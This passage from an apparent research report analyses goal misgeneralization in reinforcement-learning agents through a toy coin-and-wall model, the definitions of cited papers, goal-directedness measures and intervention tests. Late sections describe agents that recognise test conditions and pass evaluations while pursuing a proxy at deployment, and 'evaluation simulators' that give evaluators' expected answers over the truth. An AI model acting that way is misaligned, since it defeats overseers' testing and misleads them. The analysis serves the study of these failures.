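Such a diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are variables that the environment determines. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices, and utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. Every variable has a rule that gives its probabilities from its parents, and for a decision that rule is the agent's policy.

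For example, Friedl and colleagues describe a weather reporter that answers questions from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each one. It has no arrow from sunshine to the decision, because the agent can't observe sunshine directly. The developers can't observe it either, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

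In the coin-and-wall model, W, C, X and Z are chance nodes, A is the decision and R is the utility.

A distribution shift, σ, is again an intervention on the rules for some variables, and the new rules may depend on different parents. If Y stands for the changed variables and V for the unchanged ones, the new joint distribution is

P_σ = ∏_Y σ(y | new parents of Y) × ∏_V P(v | parents of V)

In our case, the only changed variable is C, whose new rule no longer depends on the wall.

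Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function Γ that assigns a policy, Γ(σ), to every shift σ, which allows for agents that adapt. For instance, if the weather reporter learns that its wind gauge is stuck at zero, a capable version stops trusting the gauge and infers the wind from other measurements. A frozen policy that receives no information about the shift is a special case, in which Γ(σ) is the same policy for every σ.

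Their definition of goal misgeneralization has two conditions. Let U be the training objective, S the set of training distributions and S̃ a set of new ones.

1. For every σ in S, the policy Γ(σ) is optimal for U.
2. For every σ in S̃, the policy Γ(σ) is optimal for some other utility, Ũ, but very suboptimal for U.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. It is very suboptimal if its expected utility is far below the best possible, but Friedl and colleagues give no threshold. The first condition means the agent was competent in training. The second is meant to exclude capability failures, because an agent that is optimal for some goal at deployment has presumably kept its capabilities.

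### When 0.98 is not good enough

The wall-seeker fails the first condition because its training return is 0.98, below the best possible return of 1.00. No frozen policy in this model could count as misgeneralizing. All four layouts occur in training, so the only optimal policy goes to the coin in all of them, and that policy also succeeds at deployment.

If training had always put the coin beside the wall, both the wall-seeker and the memoriser would have been exactly optimal. But real networks make mistakes in training, and an agent that occasionally died or got stuck would fail the condition even if it clearly pursued a proxy at deployment. Exact optimality suits the impossibility results that Friedl and colleagues prove with this definition, but it is too strict for classifying trained agents.

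Their appendix contains a way to relax it. For a theorem about an agent's beliefs, they define levels of capability by a limit on regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected utility. We can use such a limit here too, by requiring a small regret in training instead of none. The regrets in the coin-and-wall model are:

| Policy | Regret for the coin in training | Regret for the coin at deployment | Regret for the wall at deployment |
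|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wall-seeker | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Memoriser | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose regret counts as small below 0.05 and large above 0.40, and let Ũ be 1 for ending at the wall and 0 otherwise. The wall-seeker now meets both conditions, but the memoriser fails the second.

However, the classification depends partly on the deployment conditions. If the coin and wall were apart in only 30% of deployment levels, the wall-seeker's regret for the coin would be 0.30, and the agent would no longer count as misgeneralizing, even though its policy would be the same. A graded score of goal-directedness could replace some of these cut-offs, but someone would still have to decide how low a score must be to matter.

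### A utility for every policy

A more serious problem is that the second condition allows Ũ to be any utility. If Ũ is zero in every situation, every policy is optimal for it. An agent that was optimal in training and now turns in circles would therefore be optimal for "some other utility" and would count as pursuing the wrong goal.

Another definition in the same paper partly fixes this problem. Friedl and colleagues call Ũ substantially divergent from U if, under at least one shift, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. The zero utility doesn't meet this definition, because the coin-seeker is also optimal for it. Requiring substantial divergence therefore prevents us from using the zero utility to excuse a breakdown.

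This still leaves the memoriser. Let U_M be 1 in two situations and 0 in all others:

- the coin is beside the wall, and the agent ends there
- the coin and wall are apart, and the agent ends in the middle

The memoriser's return on U_M is 1.00 both in training and at deployment. It is the only optimal policy for U_M, and it reaches the coin in half the deployment levels, so U_M diverges substantially from the intended goal. With the relaxed first condition, the memoriser now counts as a case of goal misgeneralization.

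This is an example of a general result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who wants to work out a person's preferences from the person's behaviour. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if

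p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof needs only a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three degenerate pairs that fit every policy:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
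- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function reversed

The split between planner and reward is close to that between capability and goal, so the result applies to our two policies. The wall-seeker could be a good planner that values the wall, or a bad planner that values the coin and heads for the wall by mistake. The memoriser could be a good planner that values U_M, or a bad planner that values the coin and gives up in unfamiliar layouts. For each policy, the first description implies a goal failure and the second a capability failure, and both fit every action.

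Watching the policies in more levels wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy. In the more familiar problem, the observer knows that the agent is optimal but is uncertain about its goal, and new environments can show which of two goals it has. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the observer also doesn't know how rational the agent is, and could explain any new action as either a preference or a mistake. The two compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

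Friedl and colleagues avoid half of the problem by assuming that the agent plans perfectly for Ũ. But if we can choose any Ũ, we can describe every orderly failure as perfect planning for a strange goal. A designer knows more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, including the reward used in training. That still doesn't determine which goal the agent has, because an agent that valued U_M and one that valued the coin would take the same action in 98% of training levels.

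### Restricting the goals

One reply is to limit which goals may count. Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a grid with four coloured balloons and allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. Langosco and colleagues allowed only goals of reaching a particular place. In our calculation with 20 deployment levels, the choice of goals largely determines the result:

| Goals allowed | Wall-seeker's probability of being an agent | Memoriser's probability of being an agent |
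|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin; reach the wall | 0.976 | 0.0000004 |
| Every goal that depends on the end point and one object | 0.84 | 0.00001 |
| Reach the coin; reach the wall; U_M | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One goal for each of the 81 fixed rules | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding U_M to the first set raises the memoriser's probability from almost zero to 0.96. If every fixed rule has a matching goal, the agent mixture and the device mixture become identical, so every policy gets a probability of 0.50.

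The second row restricts what a utility can depend on instead of naming the allowed goals individually. A utility may depend on where the agent ends and on the position of either the wall or the coin, but not on both positions. Each such goal specifies a preferred end point for each position of that object, which gives 15 different goals. These include reaching the wall but exclude U_M, which depends on the end point and the positions of both objects. In a causal influence diagram, this restriction limits how many arrows may lead into the utility node.

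The limit depends on which variables we draw. We could define a new variable, M, as the coin's side when the coin and wall agree and "middle" when they don't. U_M would then be 1 whenever Z equals M, and would be as simple as reaching the wall. The causal model gives us a reason to prefer W and C, because the level generator has a separate rule for each and we can intervene on each separately, while M has no rule of its own. But this reason is based on how the environment works, and a trained network may represent the level differently.

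### Preferring the simpler explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not remove the need to choose goals by hand when both the planner and the reward are unknown. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short program, so no pair that fits a policy can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because a short program can build each of them from it.

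A reasonable pair, one that matches our judgement of which actions are mistakes and which reflect preferences, is likely to be more complex because it has to separate mistakes from preferences, which the policy doesn't do. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for any reasonable pair there is another of similar complexity with the opposite reward. An observer who favours simpler pairs could therefore conclude that a person wants the opposite of what they actually want. Armstrong and Mindermann call parts of the argument semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

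Simplicity is more useful if we assume a good planner and compare only the goals. We can then ask whether a goal describes the behaviour more briefly than a rule does. For a Go-playing network, it clearly does. The wall-seeker is closer to the thermostat, because "end at the wall" is no shorter than "walk towards the wall". Our model contains only one decision, so there is little behaviour for a goal to summarise. In CoinRun, the agent needs many different sequences of runs and jumps to reach the end of a level, depending on the obstacles. A short goal can summarise them all, so the case for calling the agent goal-directed is stronger there than in our model.

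Orseau and colleagues show that even this comparison depends on the observer's choices. They consider giving each device a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. But we can describe any agent as a device by adding a program that plans for its goal, so the device description is longer by at most a fixed amount. Counting computing time weakens this equivalence, because the device has to do the planning itself. However, if agents' planning time isn't counted, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by reducing an agent's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, which may be sensible but is a correction chosen to get reasonable answers.

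### Naming the goal in advance

Another reply is to require a goal to predict what the agent will do under interventions that weren't used to choose the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that every complete policy fits some reward, but not that anyone can name that reward before seeing the policy.

Simple interventions may not be enough. Suppose an observer sees what each agent does in three of the four layouts and then predicts what it will do in the fourth, where the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right. If the observer assumes that the wall-seeker's goal is to reach the wall, they correctly predict that it will go right. If they assume that the memoriser's goal is U_M, they correctly predict that it will stay put, so both goals pass this test.

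A harder test changes what the agent has to do to achieve its supposed goal. Suppose the model also lets an agent start on the left, beside the coin, with the wall on the right. If the wall-seeker pursues the wall, it should walk all the way across. If the memoriser pursues U_M, it should walk to the middle, because U_M rewards ending there when the coin and wall are apart. But a memoriser that has stored "stay" for this layout will remain on the left, contrary to the prediction, and collect the coin by accident.

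Someone could replace U_M with a goal of staying at the start whenever the coin and wall are apart. This would fit the new result, but only because they changed the goal after the prediction failed. If a goal needs a new exception after every intervention, it is no more useful than a list of the agent's actions.

We can combine these replies in a working definition, which is the report's own. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its regret for the intended goal is small in training and large at deployment, and some proxy goal meets three requirements:

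- It belongs to a set of goals that the observer fixed in advance.
- The policy's regret for it is small in both training and deployment.
- The regret stays small under further interventions, chosen after the observer named the goal.

The wall-seeker meets this definition if it crosses the level as predicted. The definition excludes the memoriser. It also excludes the coin-seeker with reversed controls, because avoiding coins isn't a proxy goal.

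Successful predictions still can't rule out an agent that values the coin and consistently mistakes the wall for it, since that agent would do everything the wall-seeker does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone can't supply. They note that people often agree about when someone else is irrational, which suggests that people share some of these assumptions. We make one too in our working definition by counting a consistent, efficient route to the wall as evidence of a goal rather than a reliable mistake.

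## Which interventions reveal the goal an agent is pursuing?

The working definition of goal misgeneralization requires a policy to keep pursuing its supposed goal under interventions chosen after someone has named that goal. Many interventions would be useless for this. Moving the coin and the wall together to the other side of a level reveals nothing, because an agent pursuing either one would follow. Separating them while filling the level with new enemies could kill the agent before it showed where it was heading. An experimenter who wants to identify the goal can instead:

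1. name the candidate goals before seeing any results
2. intervene on the variables on which those goals disagree
3. keep the level about as easy to complete as it was in training, whichever goal the agent has
4. compare where the agent ends up with where each goal would take it.

### Setting two goals against each other

In the coin-and-wall model, the candidate goals are reaching the coin and reaching the wall. These conflict only when C differs from W, so the experimenter lets the wall's side vary as usual and always puts the coin on the opposite side. We can write this intervention as do(C ≠ W). The table gives the probability of each end point (all calculations on this model are the report's own).

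| Policy | Ends at the wall, do(C ≠ W) | Ends at the coin, do(C ≠ W) | Ends at the coin, do(C = W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall-seeker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memoriser | 0 | 0 | 1 |

P(Z = W | do(C ≠ W)) is 1 for the wall-seeker and 0 for the other two, and P(Z = C | do(C ≠ W)) distinguishes the coin-seeker from the memoriser. An experimenter who recorded only the reward would have only the coin columns, which are the same for the wall-seeker and the memoriser.

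In about 2% of the training levels, the coin is already away from the wall. In the model, observing the agent in those levels would give the same result as intervening, because they differ from the other levels in no other way. In a real game, the separation may have a cause that also affects the agent's behaviour. For example, if the generator separated the coin from the wall only in very short levels, the agent might be responding to the shortness. Placing the coin by hand in levels of every length rules out that explanation.

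The experimenter also needs to test the layout and its mirror image. If the wall is on the right and the coin is on the left, an agent that always goes right appears to be seeking the wall. Across both versions, it reaches the wall and the coin equally often.

Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh for two reasons why behaviour can fail to identify a reward function. Some reward functions, such as one that is double another, always rank policies in the same order, so no experiment can separate them. Others imply the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere, and interventions can separate these. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the strong assumptions under which such experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The situation must be fully observable, the experimenter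 must be able to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly to the new environments. The memoriser violates the last assumption, so an experimenter has to check an agent's competence as well as its choices.

### Checking that the agent can still act

All three policies reach the coin when it is beside the wall, but training covered those layouts thoroughly, so this success doesn't show that an agent can cope with unfamiliar ones. A better control is a level at least as unfamiliar as the test but with a response that satisfies both goals.

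Suppose the experimenter builds a level with walls on both sides and a coin on the left. No training level looked like this, but going left reaches both a wall and the coin. The coin-seeker goes left, the wall-seeker goes to one of the walls, and the memoriser, which has no stored response for this layout, stays in the middle. This suggests that the memoriser also stood still in the test because the layout was unfamiliar, not because it was pursuing some other goal.

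Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in levels where the coin was usually in its familiar place, so their control mostly measures competence without the shift. But in CoinRun, an agent that ignores a misplaced coin and still gets past the obstacles to the end of the level shows its competence in the test itself.

Another approach is to measure competence and preference in the same runs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) did this when repeating the maze experiment in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. In the smaller mazes, a trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random one took 96, so the length of a run showed whether an agent could still navigate.

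They also needed a baseline for accidents, since an agent may step on one object on its way to the other. When they made the second object invisible, an agent heading for the yellow line still stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of runs, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that the original choice was uneven. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Even an agent with no preference might therefore have reached the gem more often. They redrew both objects and removed the dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

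It also helps to try a test on agents whose rule is already known. Gajcin and Dusparic trained an agent in a small traffic game to ignore the traffic light and rely on the car in front, which normally obeyed the light. When their algorithm made that car drive through a red light, the agent followed, while a policy that could see the light but not the other car's action stopped. They then trained a second agent to watch the light when it was red, and the algorithm found no fault in it. Correct answers on agents with known faults are a reason to trust a test on other agents, although these games were very simple.

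### The wall that the agent walked through

Moving the coin in CoinRun separates it from the end of the level but does not distinguish between two other candidate goals, "go to the wall" and "move right". The end wall is always on the right, so both goals predict the same path. Making the wall permeable, which changes the transitions but moves no objects, distinguishes them. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there or come back to it, whereas one whose goal was to move right should keep going. The agent kept going all 114 times.

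If the 114 cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that the agent would stop or turn back less than 3% of the time (the report's own calculation). This is strong evidence about its behaviour but weaker evidence about its goal, because an agent that sought the wall but had never learned to stop might also have run through it. During training, each level ended as soon as the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it never had to stay there. A control for this would be a level where both candidate goals require the agent to turn back for a while, such as one where the only way forward begins with a few steps to the left.

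The agent's critic needed a different test because it estimates reward and doesn't choose actions. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for images from each stage of a level, with and without the coin, and found that they responded to the end of the level and not to the coin. They also mapped how much each part of an image influenced the estimate, and the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

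The critic's estimates fit the goal "go to the wall", while the agent's actions fit "move right", so an experimenter needs to decide whether a test is about the estimates or the actions. The actions matter more for predicting what the agent will do.

### Preferences over many pairs

One choice between two objects doesn't show whether an agent has stable preferences. Brown and Young tested each of their 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, formed from 24 combinations of colour and shape. One colour and two of the shapes were new to all the agents. Each pair appeared in 100 mazes, so each agent completed 27,600 runs. They recorded the agent's first choice in each run, or that it reached neither object within 200 steps.

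Their score for each object, V, comes from the formula that rates chess players:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means that the agent chooses A ten times as often as B. Brown and Young set the score for "neither", where time runs out before the agent chooses an object, to zero. A negative score means that the agent chooses that object less often than it chooses neither. Scores were negative on average, since the agents did not pursue most objects. Without "neither" as an outcome, an agent that occasionally wandered into one of the objects would have seemed to prefer it. But "neither" doesn't show whether the agent was uninterested in the objects or unable to reach them.

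The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-back pairs. This figure comes from a larger group of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and it excludes pairs where the choice was close to even. No set of scores could fit the choices of an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so this accuracy suggests that the agents' preferences were fairly consistent.

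Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, but the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses over red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

The earlier choice of a yellow gem over a red line had seemed to show the opposite, that colour matters more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this choice by training 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem.

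The likely explanation is that the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks the same as the yellow one did. If it relies on the red channel, it cannot easily detect the green line, so it goes to the gem. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, agents' choices between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship, and a few agents clearly followed some other rule.

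The original test treated colour and shape as the candidate goals, but much of the behaviour depended on a single colour channel. Brown and Young used red, green and blue objects, each with only one channel, so their colours could not overlap in this way. However, they trained each agent with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that a different seed can reverse a preference. Brown and Young reply that their many combinations of training goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. Those combinations support conclusions about the agents as a group more than about any single agent.

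Earlier training also affects which candidates an experimenter should test. One of Brown and Young's agents learned first to reach a blue diamond and later to reach a red cross. It kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. A test limited to the features of its latest goal would have missed these preferences.

### A graded measure of goal-directedness

An experimenter can measure how well a goal predicts an agent's actions instead of deciding whether the agent has that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares how well we can predict the agent's actions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function U with how well we can predict them by assuming it acts at random.

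To avoid assuming that the agent is perfectly competent, they consider every level of success that a policy could have on U. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β E[U | a′, s])

where s is what the agent observes, a is its action and the sum runs over all available actions. A large positive β describes a competent agent, β = 0 a random one, and a negative β one that tends to avoid success. If there are n available actions, the score of policy π is

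MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse chooses between two directions, one of which leads to cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and if it always does so, it scores log 2, or 0.69 nats. Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores zero on a utility it can't affect.

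In the coin-and-wall model there are three actions, so the highest possible score is log 3, or about 1.10. At deployment, the wall-seeker gets this score for the goal of reaching the wall, because a very large β predicts every action correctly. For the goal of reaching the coin, the best prediction gives probability 0.50 to the coin's side and 0.25 to each of the other two actions:

0.5 log 0.50 + 0.5 log 0.25 + log 3 ≈ 0.06

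| Policy | Coin goal, training | Wall goal, training | Coin goal, deployment | Wall goal, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Wall-seeker | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| Memoriser | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The deployment scores distinguish all three policies, but the training scores are all close to the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure depends on the situations the agent acts in, so an experimenter still has to choose those situations well. They suggest that an agent's true goals might be the ones that still predict its behaviour under interventions, and leave this idea to future work.

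The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. Suppose we calculate the scores only in levels where the coin and wall are apart, since these seem the most informative. The wall-seeker never reaches the coin in these levels, so a strongly negative β predicts its actions better than chance, and its score for the coin goal rises from 0.06 to log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The memoriser, which stands still in all these levels, scores 0.41 for both goals. MacDermott and colleagues describe a correction that makes the score negative whenever the agent does worse than a random policy. This changes all three scores to −0.41, so they can't be mistaken for weak pursuit of the goal.

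If the experimenter has no particular utility in mind, the measure can use whichever utility over a chosen set of variables fits best. The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. At deployment, the memoriser scores 0.41 if the utility can depend on the memoriser's end point and one of the two objects. It scores 1.10 if the utility can depend on both objects, because the set then includes the contrived utility U_M, which rewards the memoriser for standing still whenever the coin and wall are apart. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the highest score if the variables include its own actions and the utilities are flexible enough. Leaving out the variable that the agent pursues can make the score misleadingly low. Experimenters therefore still have to choose plausible goals in advance when they use a graded score.

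Their experiments also show why an easy task is a poor test of an agent's goal. In a grid with a cliff, they enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of agents that acted optimally for each target. The agent's score on its true reward fell as the target grew, because more policies would have succeeded by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to want only those. An observer could have inferred a goal much narrower than the one the agent was optimal for.

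### How a test can mislead

Interventions can create situations so unusual that the agent's response is of little use for predicting its behavior at deployment. Gajcin and Dusparic's algorithm is designed to find unfamiliar situations. It scores a situation's novelty as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the situation occurred in recorded runs, and uses only situations that score above 0.9. A situation that occurred twice scores 0.71, so the algorithm tests the agent only in situations that occurred once or never. This is an efficient way to break learned correlations, but a failure found this way may never matter in practice. The permeable wall was also unrealistic. It helped identify what the CoinRun agent was doing, but it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would miss coins at deployment.

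A test result can also be consistent with several goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that going towards a tall, left-facing wall could explain the main CoinRun result, and they needed the permeable wall to argue against it. Other goals, including ones nobody thought to list, may produce the same behavior as "move right" in all the levels they built.

A goal is especially hard to separate from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables blocks every path between an agent's decisions and a target, the agent looks at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. In the coin-and-wall model, the end point and the coin's position together block every path from the action to the reward. An agent pursuing the reward would therefore look just as much like one trying to end up at the coin. Testing the agent with coins that give no reward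 would help only if it could find out that they give none.

A false belief can also look like an unwanted goal. For example, an agent may go to the wall because it expects to find the coin there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, we can guess fairly well. If we know what an animal wants, we can infer what it believes from its actions. We are often uncertain about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

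One response is to measure beliefs and preferences separately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this for a language model that moves through a grid described in text. The paper estimates the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its reports, and infers the model's preferences from its choices. It also alters the model's written reasoning and internal representations to test which information affects its actions. These methods can distinguish an agent with a mistaken belief about its surroundings from one with an unwanted preference. They can also identify an agent that has the relevant information but doesn't act on it, such as a wall-seeker whose network represents the coin accurately.

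All these tests assume that the agent treats a test level like a deployment level with the same layout. That assumption fails if the agent can recognize a test, perhaps from an unusual phrase in a prompt or a slightly different style of drawing. Let T be 1 in tests and 0 at deployment, and suppose the agent can see some sign of T. The graph then contains a path from T through the sign to the action, so

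P(Z = W | do(C ≠ W), T = 1) may differ from P(Z = W | do(C ≠ W), T = 0)

An agent that goes to the coin when it sees the sign and to the wall otherwise would pass every test, but its return in deployment would be 0.50. More tests with the same sign would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong answer.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose developers learn that their agent follows the wall, so they build some training levels by hand with the coin and wall apart. If those levels look slightly different from the generated ones, the agent could learn to follow the coin only in hand-built levels, and the developers would probably build their test levels by hand too. They could check for this by intervening on that difference as well, removing it from some test levels and adding it to some ordinary ones to see whether the agent's end point changes. But they can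 do this only for differences they have noticed.

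## What can behaviour in training tell us about the goal pursued later?

The tests described above need a finished agent and levels where its possible goals lead to different behaviour. Before running them, a developer has only the record of what the agent did in training. In the worst case, this record gives no information about which of two goals the agent will pursue after a shift.

### Two goals with the same optimal policies

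Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution σ:

argmax_π E_σ[U | π] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ | π]

The coin-and-wall model becomes ambiguous if the coin is always on the wall's side in training (all calculations on this model are again the report's own). An optimal policy for reaching either object then has to go to the side where both are. Neither goal constrains what the policy does in the two layouts where the objects are apart, because those layouts never occur in training. Each of them allows three possible actions, so nine fixed policies are optimal for both goals in training. At deployment, where the coin is on a random side, one of the nine earns 1.00, four earn 0.75 and four earn 0.50.

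Now suppose that a training method may produce any agent that is optimal for U in training. Suppose also that the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, so that under some shift every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly on U. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes. Their proof constructs one:

1. Take an agent that models its environment correctly and is optimal for Ũ under every distribution, old or new.
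2. On the training distributions, ambiguity makes its policies optimal for U as well, so the method may produce this agent.
3. Under the shift where the two utilities diverge, the agent is still optimal for Ũ but does very badly on U.

In our model, the wall-seeker is such an agent. Its training return is a perfect 1.00, and its deployment return is 0.50.

The second step requires only half of the definition, namely that every optimal policy for Ũ is also optimal for U. The reverse need not hold, so the argument also covers a proxy that is more demanding than the intended goal during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same one-way condition to define a non-distinguishing level.

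The result concerns what training may produce, but doesn't establish how likely it is. Real learning algorithms favour some policies over others, as the differences between models in the multiple-choice experiment suggest. A developer who knew that an algorithm favoured coins over walls could avoid the conclusion, but would need evidence other than the training rewards to know this. The memoriser is also one of the nine optimal policies, so a perfect training record can't rule out a capability failure either.

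Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer reward functions from behaviour, face the same problem when they observe an agent. Amin and Singh call it experimental unidentifiability. Adding an environment where the goals conflict helps both observers and developers, but a developer has to add it during training to affect what the agent learns, while an observer can add it afterwards. Behaviour also can't distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by two, but this is harmless because both favour the same behaviour in every environment.

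### Evaluators who are right throughout training

Friedl and colleagues apply their result to question-answering agents. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. Let Y be whether the code is correct, E the engineer's judgement and D the agent's answer. The agent earns a reward when D equals E.

If the engineer is right about every training example, E always equals Y, so the same policies are optimal whether the goal is to give the true answer or the answer the engineer would give. The two goals require different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. The engineer's judgement corresponds to the wall here, and the truth to the coin. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the engineer's answer an evaluation simulator.

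One proof shows that, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, a training method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent (one that reports whatever it considers most likely). This applies when the evaluator makes mistakes under at least one other distribution and the method does not favour any of the agents that do equally well in training.

Imperfect feedback can be worse. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict from what it observes, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. That would be reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. Random mistakes are less harmful because the agent cannot predict them and may still do best by answering honestly.

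### A known goal and unknown beliefs

The agent in the proof understands its environment perfectly but has the wrong goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts from the opposite case, in which the observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs. The paper assumes that the agent's world model is a structural causal model, M̂, and that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under M̂. The utility, Y, lies between 0 and 1.

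An agent is grounded if its world model gives the right probabilities for the consequences of every decision in the training environment. With V for all the variables and d for a decision, this means

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

where the left side is the agent's belief and the right side is what actually happens. Many world models can satisfy this equation and still disagree about what would happen after a shift, σ. The observer therefore considers the preference gap between two decisions:

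Δ(d over d\*) = E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d)] − E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d\*)]

If this gap is positive in every world model that fits the data, the agent will not choose d\*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

Their first theorem covers shifts that set a variable Z to a fixed value z. If the agent observes nothing before deciding, it is weakly predictable if and only if some pair of decisions satisfies

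P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] > P_d\*(z) E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z)

The left side is the worst result d could have after the shift, and the right side is the best result d\* could have. When Z would have been z anyway, setting it to z changes nothing, so the training results still apply. Otherwise, the agent might believe anything. The full theorem adjusts both sides for whatever the agent observes first. When no pair satisfies the inequality, the observer can construct two world models that fit the same data and lead to opposite choices.

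Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Z is the patient's blood pressure, and Y is 1 if a marker indicates health. In training, 40% of patients have Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third.

Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. This changes nothing for the first 40% of patients, but the observer doesn't know what the system believes about the other 60%. In the system's world model, treatment 1 could therefore help anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40, and the gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80. Both lower bounds are negative,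 so the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 did better in training.

The same calculation for the coin-and-wall model gives a strange result. Suppose the level generator first decides whether to separate the coin from the wall, which it does in 2% of training levels, and an experimenter then forces it to separate them every time. The observer knows that the agent wants the coin. Going to the coin always succeeded in the separated training levels and going to the wall always failed, so the lower bound on the gap for the coin over the wall is

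0.02 + 0.02 − 1 = −0.96

The observer can't rule out that this agent will go to the wall. The agent would go there only if it believed that, in levels where the coin and the wall would normally be together, separating them makes the coin worthless and the wall valuable. Nothing in the training data contradicts this belief.

We can exclude this possibility by assuming that no hidden factor influences both the decision to separate the objects and the value of reaching them. The rare separated levels then show what would happen in all levels, so the gap is 1 and the agent is strongly predictable. Bellot and colleagues also show that the bounds tighten when the observer can rule out some hidden common causes, or when the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has experimented on some of the variables.

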